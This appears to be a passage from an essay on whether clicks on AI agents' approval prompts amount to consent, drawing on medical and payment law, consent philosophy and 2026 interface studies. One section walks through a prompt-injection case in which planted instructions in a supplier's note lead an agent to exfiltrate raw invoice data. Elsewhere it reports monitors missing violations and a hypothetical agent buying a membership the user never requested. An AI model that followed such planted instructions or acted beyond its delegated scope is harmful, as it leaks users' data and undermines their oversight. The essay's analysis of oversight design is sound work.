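Medical law protects a patient's right to decide what happens to her body. Hospitals ask patients to sign forms, but a signature is only evidence of consent. In the English case *Chatterton v. Gerson* (1981), the judge said that a signed form would be no defence if nobody had explained the procedure, because the patient would have consented "in form only, not in reality". A patient can also consent without a form, for example by holding out an arm for a blood test.

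A patient who understands in broad terms what a surgeon will do has usually consented to being touched, so the surgeon hasn't committed battery. But if the surgeon left out an important risk, the patient may still be able to sue for negligence. Most disputes about informed consent are negligence claims that depend on which risks a doctor must mention.

American courts used to decide what doctors had to tell patients mainly by asking what other doctors would have disclosed. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) changed that in Washington, DC. William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, without telling him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and was soon paralysed from the waist down. The federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's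 position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. To win damages, a patient must also show that a reasonable person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment.

The UK Supreme Court adopted and extended a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, so there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because the chance of serious injury was small and she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

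Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, and anything else the doctor should know would matter to this particular patient. The judges added that a doctor doesn't fulfil this duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail, or by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form".

Not every court has followed. Many American states still measure disclosure by what doctors customarily say, and some give signed forms extra weight. In Texas, a doctor who uses the official form to make the disclosures required by an official list is legally presumed to have disclosed enough, unless the patient rebuts that presumption.

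Nobody has imposed a duty like this on the makers of AI agents, and a doctor's conversation with a patient would be excessive for most bookings. But the test for what to disclose works well for agents too. A reasonable traveller would consider a renewing membership significant, and the program had the terms when it wrote the prompt. The second part of *Montgomery* could matter even more for an agent that remembers its user. If the user had once told the program that the trip might fall through, that would have been a special reason for it to mention that the fare was non-refundable.

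### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns people who supervise an AI system, often for someone else's benefit. For example, a recruiter might approve a program's decisions to reject job applicants. The article is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of the applicants, who never see the "Approve" button.

The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under a separate article, organizations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

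An "Approve" button is therefore not enough if the recruiter has no time to look at the applications or no authority to disagree with the program. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and overseers who are aware of automation bias can still fall into it.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, for example by face, the law requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This helps only if both people actually check the match. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If two people each approved bad matches at that rate, independently of each other, both would approve about 75% of them.

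Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A program that books flights isn't on the list. Even if it were, the Act's duties for organizations that use AI don't apply to a person using it privately.

The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and Cornelißen reports that the change has been in force since July. The Council had asked to move the deadline to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

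*Anumati* (2026) would apply the idea of oversight to agents more broadly. It argues that people can't oversee an agent effectively unless they can find out which policies it accepted, which clauses it considered and how it reasoned. This information would help a user after a bad purchase, but it wouldn't make them look at the approval prompt beforehand.

### Authorized and unauthorized payments

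Payment law protects people from losing money through transfers they didn't authorize. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and bank accounts. Under these rules, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

A large exception applies when a consumer gives someone a card or code and permission to use it. If that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable for transactions made before they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. A father who lends his daughter a debit card for $50 of groceries can't make the bank refund the $300 she spends on shoes. The exception doesn't cover a thief who got the card through robbery or fraud.

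These rules are hard to apply to an AI agent because it isn't a "person". If it is only a tool, the consumer started the transfer, so it can't be unauthorized. If the company that runs the agent started it, the consumer probably gave that company the means of access, and the exception applies. Either way, a user whose agent overspends will have trouble getting a refund from the bank. The user has a better argument if the agent followed instructions that a criminal had hidden on a web page, because the criminal used the card through fraud.

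Consumers have strong protection if a transfer is unauthorized. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. A consumer who reports a lost card within two business days of discovering the loss can lose at most $50, and one who reports it later can usually lose at most $500. But someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes after that. Ordinary carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits.

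Credit cards come under a different law, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The law treats a purchase as authorized if the user of the card had actual, implied or *apparent* authority. That makes it easier for a bank to argue that a cardholder who linked a card to a shopping agent has to pay for what the agent buys.

In the EU, a 2015 directive makes a payment authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, although the payer may have to bear up to €50 if someone stole or misused the card.

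Payers bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they intentionally or through gross negligence broke their duty to keep their card and security codes safe. The directive's example of gross negligence is keeping the code beside the card, where others can easily find it. The same mistake wouldn't raise an American consumer's liability.

A European user who gives an agent a banking password takes a greater risk than an American one. The directive lets licensed payment companies start payments with the user's explicit consent, but an ordinary agent may have no licence. If the agent then pays a thief, the bank could argue that the user deliberately broke the duty to keep the password safe. The user's best reply may be that the bank failed to require strong authentication, because in that case the user bears the loss only if they acted fraudulently.

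Strong authentication requires two independent kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the recipient, and the approval is valid only for that amount and recipient. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that this step still applies when an agent pays on someone's behalf. Rida also describes how the EU's planned digital identity wallet could hold a certificate stating that an agent "may purchase up to €100" for its user. A shop could check the certificate before accepting the order.

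In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced similar tools, which give an agent a token in place of the card number. Tokens can help a bank see that an agent placed an order and whether it stayed within set limits, but they don't replace the legal tests for authorization.

### Who has to prove what

| Body of law | What someone has to show | Who has to prove it | Who bears the loss if the approval wasn't good enough |
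|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | A free, specific, informed and active choice | The company using the data | The company, through fines and compensation |
| Medical disclosure | Whether the doctor explained the significant risks | Usually the patient, who must also prove that the omission caused harm | The doctor or hospital if the patient succeeds, otherwise the patient |
| US debit payments | That the consumer or someone with authority made the transfer | The bank | The bank, apart from the consumer's limited share |
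| EU payments | That the payer consented in the agreed form | The bank | The bank, unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | That competent people can understand, override and stop the system | The maker and the organization using it, if a regulator asks | They risk fines, but the article gives the person harmed no compensation |

Medical law has the most demanding standard of disclosure, but the patient has to prove that the doctor fell short of it. Years later, the signed form may be the best record of what happened, so it can protect a doctor who explained very little. Banks get less protection from their records because the burden of proof is on them.

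American payment law also, oddly, protects people who are careless with a PIN more than people who are careless about approving payments. Someone who writes a PIN on a card and loses it is still largely protected, because a thief's payment is unauthorized. Someone who approves a payment without looking has authorized it, so the limits on liability don't apply. Even in Europe, gross negligence matters only if the payment was unauthorized.

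### The $480 payment

Suppose the user in the travel case lives in Ohio, linked a debit card to the program, approved a prompt that showed the price and airline, and received a ticket. The debit payment was authorized, and the bank could probably prove it with the log. The non-refundable fare makes no difference, because payment law addresses whether the money should have left the account, regardless of whether the purchase was a good one.

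The user has a much better case against the membership's renewal charges. Regulation E requires a consumer's written or electronic authorization for regular debits, and the terms must be clear and easy to understand. A link in a prompt about a flight is very unlikely to meet that standard. A separate federal law on online subscriptions requires the seller to disclose the important terms clearly and get the customer's "express informed consent" before charging. The bank might still argue that the user gave the seller the means to charge the card, so the user should promptly tell the bank that the seller has no permission to charge it.

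Suppose the user lives in France. The bank's app would normally show the amount and the airline and ask for a fingerprint. A user who gave the fingerprint within a second would have authorized the payment, just as in Ohio. If the bank never asked and relied only on the program's click, the user could argue that they hadn't consented in the agreed form. That argument might succeed on a technicality but would be hard to defend morally, because the user did tell the program to pay.

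European consumer law could still release the user from the purchase. A seller's order button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay, or the customer isn't bound. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a guest reserved hotel rooms on Booking.com by pressing a button that read "complete booking" in German, didn't turn up, and received a bill for €2,240. The CJEU held that only the words on the button mattered, and left it to a German court to decide whether people understand those words as a promise to pay. In the travel case, the relevant button is the one on the airline's page, which the program pressed and the user never saw.

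The French user could also challenge the renewal charges. If the bank's screen showed only $480 and the airline, the user has a strong argument that they never consented to later payments to a membership seller. The bank would then have to refund those payments, provided the user reported them promptly and within 13 months.

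## Does an unexamined approval give moral permission?

A rule may require a court or a bank to treat a click as consent, but the person who clicked can still have a moral complaint. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Tom Dougherty calls consent valid if it releases someone from a duty. A dentist has a duty not to pull people's teeth, and a patient's valid consent releases the dentist from that duty for one tooth. In the travel case, the program's maker has a duty not to let the program spend the user's money without permission. Philosophers disagree about what would make a one-second click on prompt 41 release the maker from that duty.

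### The usual conditions

Bioethicists usually list five elements of consent: capacity to decide, disclosure of relevant information, understanding, voluntariness, and an intentional act of giving permission. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp accept a list like this as a description of medical and legal practice, but not as a definition. For example, a physician who needs an operation they already know well can give well-informed consent without any disclosure.

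Capacity and voluntariness are easy to establish in the travel case. An adult who can plan a trip can decide to book a flight, and nobody threatened the user. The click was probably intentional too, since people who lock their front door from habit still lock it intentionally. But someone who mistakes a permission prompt for a low-battery warning and clicks to get rid of it hasn't given permission, because they don't know they are being asked for it.

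The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a stricter account, in which the person must also give "full or adequate attention". How strict this is depends on what counts as "adequate", and a request to list the files in a folder surely needs less attention than a $480 purchase.

### What the user agreed to

People consent to an act under a particular description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*. But every act has countless accurate descriptions. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that the relevant one describes how both people understand the consent to change their rights toward each other. For example, a patient who lets a doctor draw blood permits her to put a needle in his arm, but not to hug him.

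In one of their cases, Vincent agrees to let a doctor insert "a needle" for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but she means a much wider one, which he would have refused. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to the wide one, even if it surprises him. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, and she meant only the wide kind, they failed to communicate and he consented to neither.

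The non-refundable fare is like the wide needle. Most people probably take "booking" to mean a ticket on whatever ordinary conditions come with the price, so their consent covers a non-refundable one. The membership isn't a kind of flight booking, so consent to the booking doesn't cover it. The result would be more awkward if the seller offered the flight and the membership only as a package. The program's request would then have referred to the package and the user's approval only to a flight, so on this account the user might not have consented to the purchase at all.

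Consent can still be broad. Dougherty imagines a patient who expects a camera examination but tells the nurse that a biopsy would be fine too. The patient has consented to the biopsy despite wrongly expecting the camera. In the same way, a traveller can permit a program to book any of three flights without knowing which it will choose. Even a person who agrees to "a surprise" has some range of things in mind, and can object to being punched. A standing permission to "handle the trip" probably works the same way, covering the sorts of action the user could have had in mind.

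### Understanding as a requirement

Under Faden and Beauchamp's theory of autonomous authorization, someone who understands too little of what they are approving does not give valid consent. The best argument for this is that someone who authorizes an act takes responsibility for it, and the user could hardly take responsibility for a membership they had never heard of.

The theory works less well for the 40 harmless steps. If the user barely looked at those prompts, the approvals may all have been invalid, even though the user would have been happy with every step. But Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make all the treatment decisions. Similarly, a user who asks a program to plan a trip may have authorized the routine steps in advance, in which case the 40 clicks added no further permission.

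A larger objection comes from medical research. People in clinical trials often believe that a doctor is choosing the best treatment for them personally, when the trial follows a fixed protocol. PRIM&R's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance* explains that the theory seems to imply that their consent is invalid and the research unethical. Most people who hold the theory don't accept that conclusion. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer thought this inconsistency pointed to a flaw in the theory, but its supporters may just be reluctant to condemn so much research.

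### Fair treatment of both sides

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) propose that consent is valid if people are treated fairly in reaching a decision that fits their preferences and values. On this view, how much they need to understand depends on what they stand to lose.

PRIM&R, a research ethics organization, describes two trials that Miller and Wertheimer compare. One assigns people at random to two standard treatments for depression, with similar expected risks and benefits. Some participants think the doctor is choosing their treatment, even though the researchers explained the study clearly. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to exclude these people, who chose freely and may well benefit. The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. In that trial, the same mistake could lead someone to give up effective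 treatment without realizing it, so it invalidates consent.

Under the model, the interests of the person who relies on the consent also count. Researchers need to know when they may proceed, and it would be unreasonable to make them rigorously test everyone's comprehension in a low-risk study. This is an advantage in the travel case, because the airline received a complete order and may have turned away another customer for the seat.

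On this model, the 40 quick approvals and the approval of the flight were valid. The flight approval probably also covered the fare condition if the user wanted a cheap ticket. It didn't cover the membership, because the membership creates a continuing cost that the user had shown no interest in, and nothing in the prompt hinted at it.

PRIM&R's director objects that people should understand they are research subjects even if the risk is low. By the same reasoning, people should know they are buying something even if it costs $2. That seems right as a minimum requirement, and Miller and Wertheimer could add it to their view without changing much else.

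### Deceit and withheld information

Other philosophers look for the fault in how people communicate. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. They see consent mainly as a way to permit limited actions that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting someone's skin.

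*Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes an earlier work in which O'Neill suggested that genuine consent requires patients to be "neither coerced nor deceived" and able to judge this for themselves. They should also have "extendable information", meaning easy access to further layers of detail. Prompt 41 seems to meet that last requirement, since the details are one click away. But the first layer mentions only a booking, so the user has no reason to look for a membership in the second.

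Millum and Bromwich require people to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. They don't require people to understand the risks. Suppose a doctor knows of three risks of an experimental injection and tells her patient, Miguel, about only two. Millum and Bromwich agree that his consent is invalid, but they attribute this to the doctor controlling his decision by withholding information she had reason to think he would want. If the injection also had a fourth risk that no scientist knew about, his ignorance of it wouldn't invalidate his consent.

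The doctor also doesn't have to mention that the study's lead researcher has a bushy beard, even if beards terrify Miguel, because she has no reason to think it relevant. If Miguel had already learned about the third risk elsewhere, her silence about it would be disrespectful, but his consent would still be valid.

Putting the membership behind a link looks much like the doctor's silence, because the program had the terms and its maker had reason to think users would want to know about it. If the seller had hidden the membership from the program too, the maker would have withheld nothing, but the user still wouldn't have consented to the membership, because it wasn't part of the booking as they understood it.

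Dougherty describes a case in which honesty alone doesn't seem to be enough for valid consent. A medic finds a refugee trapped under rubble, and they share no language. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could instead wait for engineers, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses and kills the refugee, or prop up the structure, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic gestures about moving, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing, but the thumbs-up doesn't seem to be valid consent to the risk of paralysis. Dougherty concludes that the medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead.

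Dougherty therefore requires both that whoever seeks consent take reasonable steps to disclose what matters and that the person giving it understand the major risks and alternatives. This seems more convincing than either condition alone. Refusing takes less understanding than consenting, and a thumbs-down could have made it harder to justify moving the refugee. Similarly, an agent should stop if a user clicks "Deny" by reflex, even though a reflexive "Approve" may not be enough for it to go ahead.

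### Protective institutions

Users of an AI service often can't know what they are agreeing to, because the service may change how it works after they agree. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this "radical ignorance" and notes that people still seem able to give informed consent in some other settings where they face it. It argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy.

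Air travel may be an example. Passengers know almost nothing about how an airline maintains its engines, but inspectors check them, and passengers can sue a negligent airline. It seems reasonable to say they consent to the flight and its ordinary risks. The approach is attractive for AI agents because nobody can study every action of a program that takes hundreds.

In the travel case, the result depends on which protections exist. If sellers had to get a separate "yes" before starting a membership, users could safely approve bookings at a glance. A right to a refund would protect the user's money, but it wouldn't show that they had chosen the membership. Pozen and Levinson (2026) distinguish legal responses that shore up consent from those that accommodate its failure, and a refund seems to be the second kind.

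Strong institutions may also make consent less important. If regulators ensured that every action the program could take was acceptable, their rules would justify its conduct more than the click would. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes a related point about health care, where many decisions rest on beneficence and justice instead of respect for the patient's autonomy. But no regulator knows whether this user wants to fly on Friday, so the user still has to choose the flight.

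### Asking not to know

If the user had told the program at the start, "Book something suitable and spare me the details," honouring that request would be compatible with all four positions. The user would have made the decision autonomously, honouring it would be fair, the program wouldn't be deceiving anyone by staying quiet when asked to, and institutions could limit any damage.

Dougherty argues that ignorance doesn't always invalidate consent when one person has properly disclosed a fact and the other chooses not to learn it. Dougherty imagines officials who put up a sign about hazardous waste that begins with the word "Warning". A pedestrian who reads only that word and walks on can't blame the officials for their own ignorance of the rest. Dougherty says the same about people who tick a box without reading terms of reasonable length.

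A person can accept an unknown risk only if they have at least a rough idea of how likely and how bad it is. Patients who can't follow an explanation of side effects can still learn that minor ones are common, and agree on that basis. A user who waives "the details" of a $480 ticket can accept that they might lose the $480. But they have no reason to think the details include a second purchase, so the waiver probably doesn't cover the membership. The Stanford entry also suggests that a waiver is easier to accept if the person can take it back, for example by asking to see the details again.

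A habitual click isn't a waiver of this kind, because the user never decided to do without the information. Someone who thinks "there is probably something behind that link, but I don't care" comes closer to one, and could hardly complain about an ordinary fare condition.

### When the maker knows that nobody reads

Suppose the maker's logs show that nearly everyone approves prompts like number 41 within a second and that hardly anyone opens the link. According to Dougherty, how much someone must do to inform another person depends partly on the evidence about what that person has understood. In a low-risk study, an information sheet may be enough for an ordinary participant, but if a participant reports not understanding it, the researcher may have to talk it through. The logs give the maker similar evidence about most of its users.

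Not every prompt needs a fuller explanation. In an example from the Stanford entry, a busy nurse realizes that a patient knows very little about blood draws. She doesn't owe the patient a long account of the risks, because they are remote and minor. The maker could likewise leave the 40 harmless prompts as they are, but it can't rely on a link it knows people ignore to disclose a yearly charge.

Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, imagines a research participant who has had a fair opportunity to learn about a trial but doesn't want to. If a researcher who knows this shouldn't enrol the participant, the autonomous authorization view easily explains why. This is harder to explain on the view that consent requires only a fair opportunity to learn, because the participant had one. Miller and Wertheimer's model partly avoids this difficulty because it requires more checking as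 the stakes rise.

A maker could also exploit the habit, for example by adding trivial prompts so that people click through the expensive one. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* discusses the philosopher David Owens's view that an influence invalidates consent if it wrongs the person consenting. Wearing down someone's attention before asking them for money fairly clearly wrongs them. The maker couldn't then defend the purchase by pointing to the click, though an airline that didn't know about the prompts might be blameless in accepting the order.

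### Other people's claims

Suppose the user is travelling with a friend and has copies of both passports on a laptop. The program displays the prompt "Upload passenger documents?" and the user approves. The program sends both to a discount site that leaks them.

The user could permit the program to share their own passport, but not the friend's. Faden and Beauchamp describe authorization as passing on whatever right, power or control a person has, so the user can't pass on any that belongs to the friend. Millum and Bromwich reach the same result because they hold that consent changes the rights between the person giving it and the person receiving it. The user's consent therefore doesn't change the friend's claim to privacy.

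All four positions should therefore agree that the user's approval doesn't give permission to send the friend's passport, however carefully the user read the prompt. Better understanding, fairer terms and complete honesty towards the user wouldn't help, because the user is the wrong person to ask. Institutions could change this only by giving one person authority to decide for another, as the law does for parents of young children. The friend could also give the user that authority by saying, "Send my passport wherever you need to."

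According to *Advance research directives*, once one person permits another to do something, a third person no longer has any duty or right to stop it. If a user lets a program delete the user's own holiday photos, a friend has no duty or right to stop the deletion. But if the photos are in an album the two share, the friend keeps any claim to their own pictures.

When an agent sends messages, publishes posts or handles other people's files, the user's approval may remove the user's own grounds for complaint while leaving everyone else's in place.

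### Responsibility without consent

A person can be responsible for an action they never validly permitted. Millum and Bromwich discuss Miller and Wertheimer's example of a woman who mishears a request to borrow her lawn blower as a request to borrow her lawn mower. She says yes, although she wouldn't have lent the blower. The borrower does nothing wrong by taking the blower, and for Miller and Wertheimer this matters more than whether she "really" consented.

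Millum and Bromwich reply that the validity of consent still matters if someone can undo the mistake. If the neighbour had asked to keep the blower and her consent was invalid, she would have reason to ask for it back. Whether she is entitled to it depends partly on whether the mistake was her fault and how much returning it would burden him.

The same issue can arise in the travel case with an honest prompt. Suppose prompt 41 had read, "Complete booking, $480. Also starts a membership at $90 a year," and the user had still clicked within a second, noticing only the $480. Nobody deceived them, and Miller and Wertheimer would probably accept the consent as valid, at least if $90 is a modest sum for this user. Faden and Beauchamp would have to reject it, because the user didn't understand that they were joining anything. Millum and Bromwich might reject it too, since the user and the maker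 had different ideas of what the click would permit. On the institutional approach, the answer would depend on whether the user had other protection, such as an easy way to cancel.

Dougherty's principle about chosen ignorance doesn't clearly settle this, because it covers only some facts. Dougherty tentatively accepts that people must understand the basic nature of what they permit. A second purchase seems to be part of that basic nature, but the membership's renewal date does not.

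The most plausible answer is that the user didn't consent to the membership but must bear some of the cost of not looking. Suppose the seller has already spent $12 sending a welcome pack. A user who objects promptly should perhaps pay the $12 to compensate for a loss their carelessness caused. They wouldn't owe the $90, because that is the price of a membership they never agreed to buy. In the original case, where the prompt didn't mention the membership, even charging the $12 would be hard to justify.

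A user's carelessness also doesn't give anyone else permission to take advantage of it. Millum and Bromwich note that it can be impermissible to act on a person's invalid consent even when that person is to blame for giving it. If an agent's maker can see that a user is clicking blindly through expensive purchases, it can't excuse itself by saying the user should have looked.

The user owes the friend something too. A user who approved the upload of the friend's passport without looking should help put things right, and so should one who read every word and approved it anyway. The second user had no more authority over the passport than the first, but is more to blame because they knew what would happen.

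The maker's share of the blame depends on what it did to help the user choose well. Dougherty draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who discusses a pedestrian injured by hazardous waste that officials have dug up. Responsibility for the injury depends both on what the pedestrian was thinking and on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and publicized the danger. A maker that writes "passenger documents" in its prompt without specifying whose has done a poor job of publicizing the danger.

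### Permission over a long delegation

These theories mostly concern a single act of consent, but an agent may work for someone for months. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes five conditions for the whole relationship. Users must authorize the delegation, and its scope must be limited. They must also be able to work out what the agent did and why, be able to challenge or stop it, and keep the practical ability to supervise it.

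Mateescu argues that accepting a platform's general terms isn't enough to authorize an agent, because users need to decide which activities they are delegating and be able to change their minds. By that standard, the travel program's terms didn't authorize it to start a membership. A spending limit would help set the scope of the delegation, and a record of the agent's actions would help the user understand them, but the user could do little to challenge the purchase of a non-refundable ticket afterwards.

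Mateescu also warns that users may remain formally responsible for what agents do while taking less and less part in it. This is a good reason to consider more than the individual click. If a maker's design gradually makes supervision impractical, it seems unfair to hold the user as responsible as when supervision was still practical.

The condition about keeping the ability to supervise is the hardest to check. Mateescu suggests "active confirmations" as one sign of it, and approval prompts are meant to provide them. But a user who has approved 41 prompts without looking has confirmed every one of them and may be worse at supervising the agent than when they started.

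## Can approval steps be designed to deserve more weight?

If users approve everything within a second, a company can change its prompts instead of relying on those approvals. An approval is better evidence that an action is safe if people approve safe actions much more often than dangerous ones, and it is better consent if they understood what they were approving. Experiments from 2026 suggest that showing people more of the relevant facts improves approvals in both ways, but that giving them more settings to choose from doesn't reliably help.

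### Showing what the steps add up to

An ordinary approval prompt shows only the next step, which can look harmless on its own. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allowed emails to this auditor and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

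Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, starts with the user's restriction in the user's own words. Below that are the exact tool, file and recipient, recorded by separate monitoring software so that the user needn't trust the agent's description. One sentence then explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that sentence. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge it.

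In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported a test in which 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to answer 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The first interface was a conventional prompt. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also showed the user's restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence. A higher likelihood ratio in the table means that an approval is better evidence of whether a request is safe.

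| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Likelihood ratio | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Prompt with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.5 | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

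If 10% of an agent's requests were unsafe, about 6% of the approved ones would be unsafe with the conventional prompt and 3% with the ledger. Most of that improvement came from the extra facts. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence for showing people the history is therefore much stronger than the evidence for arranging it as a ledger. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

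Half the requests were unsafe, which may have kept the volunteers alert. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, only ten of them unsafe, and people still approve at the rates in the table. Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse 58 more safe ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. With so few unsafe requests, people would probably also become less careful, making three an overestimate. A screen like this makes sense for a few important actions, but it would be a nuisance if it appeared for every action.

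Users also have to trust the sentence describing the consequence. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and they propose testing whether users catch deliberate errors. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software missed seven of 120 violations and gave inconclusive results for six more.

The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. When it stopped every action it flagged or couldn't judge, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. This suggests that people should mainly decide the cases the software can't judge.

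### Rules that users write in advance

A user could also settle some questions before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions. Another 35 first set standing rules by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

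The rules made people worse at blocking actions that overreached. People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the seven such actions, compared with 60% among people who decided on every action. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points. Yan had added some participants to the rules group late, without random assignment, but excluding them made the gap slightly larger.

The main reason is that people put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they approved 133 by hand, and their "automatically" rules let through the other 15. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the rules sent back to them, while the group without rules approved 40%.

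People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining answers may have come from a more permissive group. But that can't explain the overall result, because the 40% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't show this.

The private-information rules are the hardest to defend. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They then approved 17 of 23 requests to read their private messages. They couldn't have known in advance that every such action would be overreach, and in other categories, broad "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But some people went against their own stated views. Before the simulation, participants had said what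 they wanted an assistant to do in similar situations. Of 56 overreaching requests that matched an earlier answer of "never", they approved 24.

All the groups reported feeling in control, including the one that blocked the least. A company therefore can't cite users' sense of control as proof that its approval step works.

### Permissions with narrower limits

Yan's categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had mentioned. A narrower rule might be easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system built to offer such rules at the moment of approval.

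Suppose an agent preparing a sales email asks to search a folder for prices. Many agents offer only "Allow once" and "Always allow", and the second option covers every later search anywhere on the computer. ConLeash offers choices such as "always allow searches in the sales folder". ConLeash records where the information comes from, where it may go, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. A later request within those limits goes through without a prompt. If the agent tries to search the user's home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

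Sixteen people tried both ConLeash's prompts and ordinary ones. They chose a limited "Always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited "Always allow" for 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions through under permissions people had already given. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

These results show that people will use limited permissions, but not that they choose the limits well. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Some may have clicked the new options for the same reason. Even so, people who click carelessly give away less when the permission is limited.

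Users could also state absolute limits in ordinary language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). ConLeash enforced 45 of 48 such instructions. It failed on vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos". It also can't yet handle time limits, such as permission for one day only.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven defined permissions formally, and twelve enforced them predictably without leaving the decision to an AI model, but none fully did all three. The commercial agents they tested mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. Michael and Roesner concluded that asking users to approve actions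 can create an "appearance of control" while reducing their actual control.

### Approving a whole plan

People may pay more attention to plans than to single steps, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which separate prompts hide. If the travel program had begun with "Find a Friday flight, book the cheapest one and join the airline's membership scheme", the user would have had a good chance of noticing the last part.

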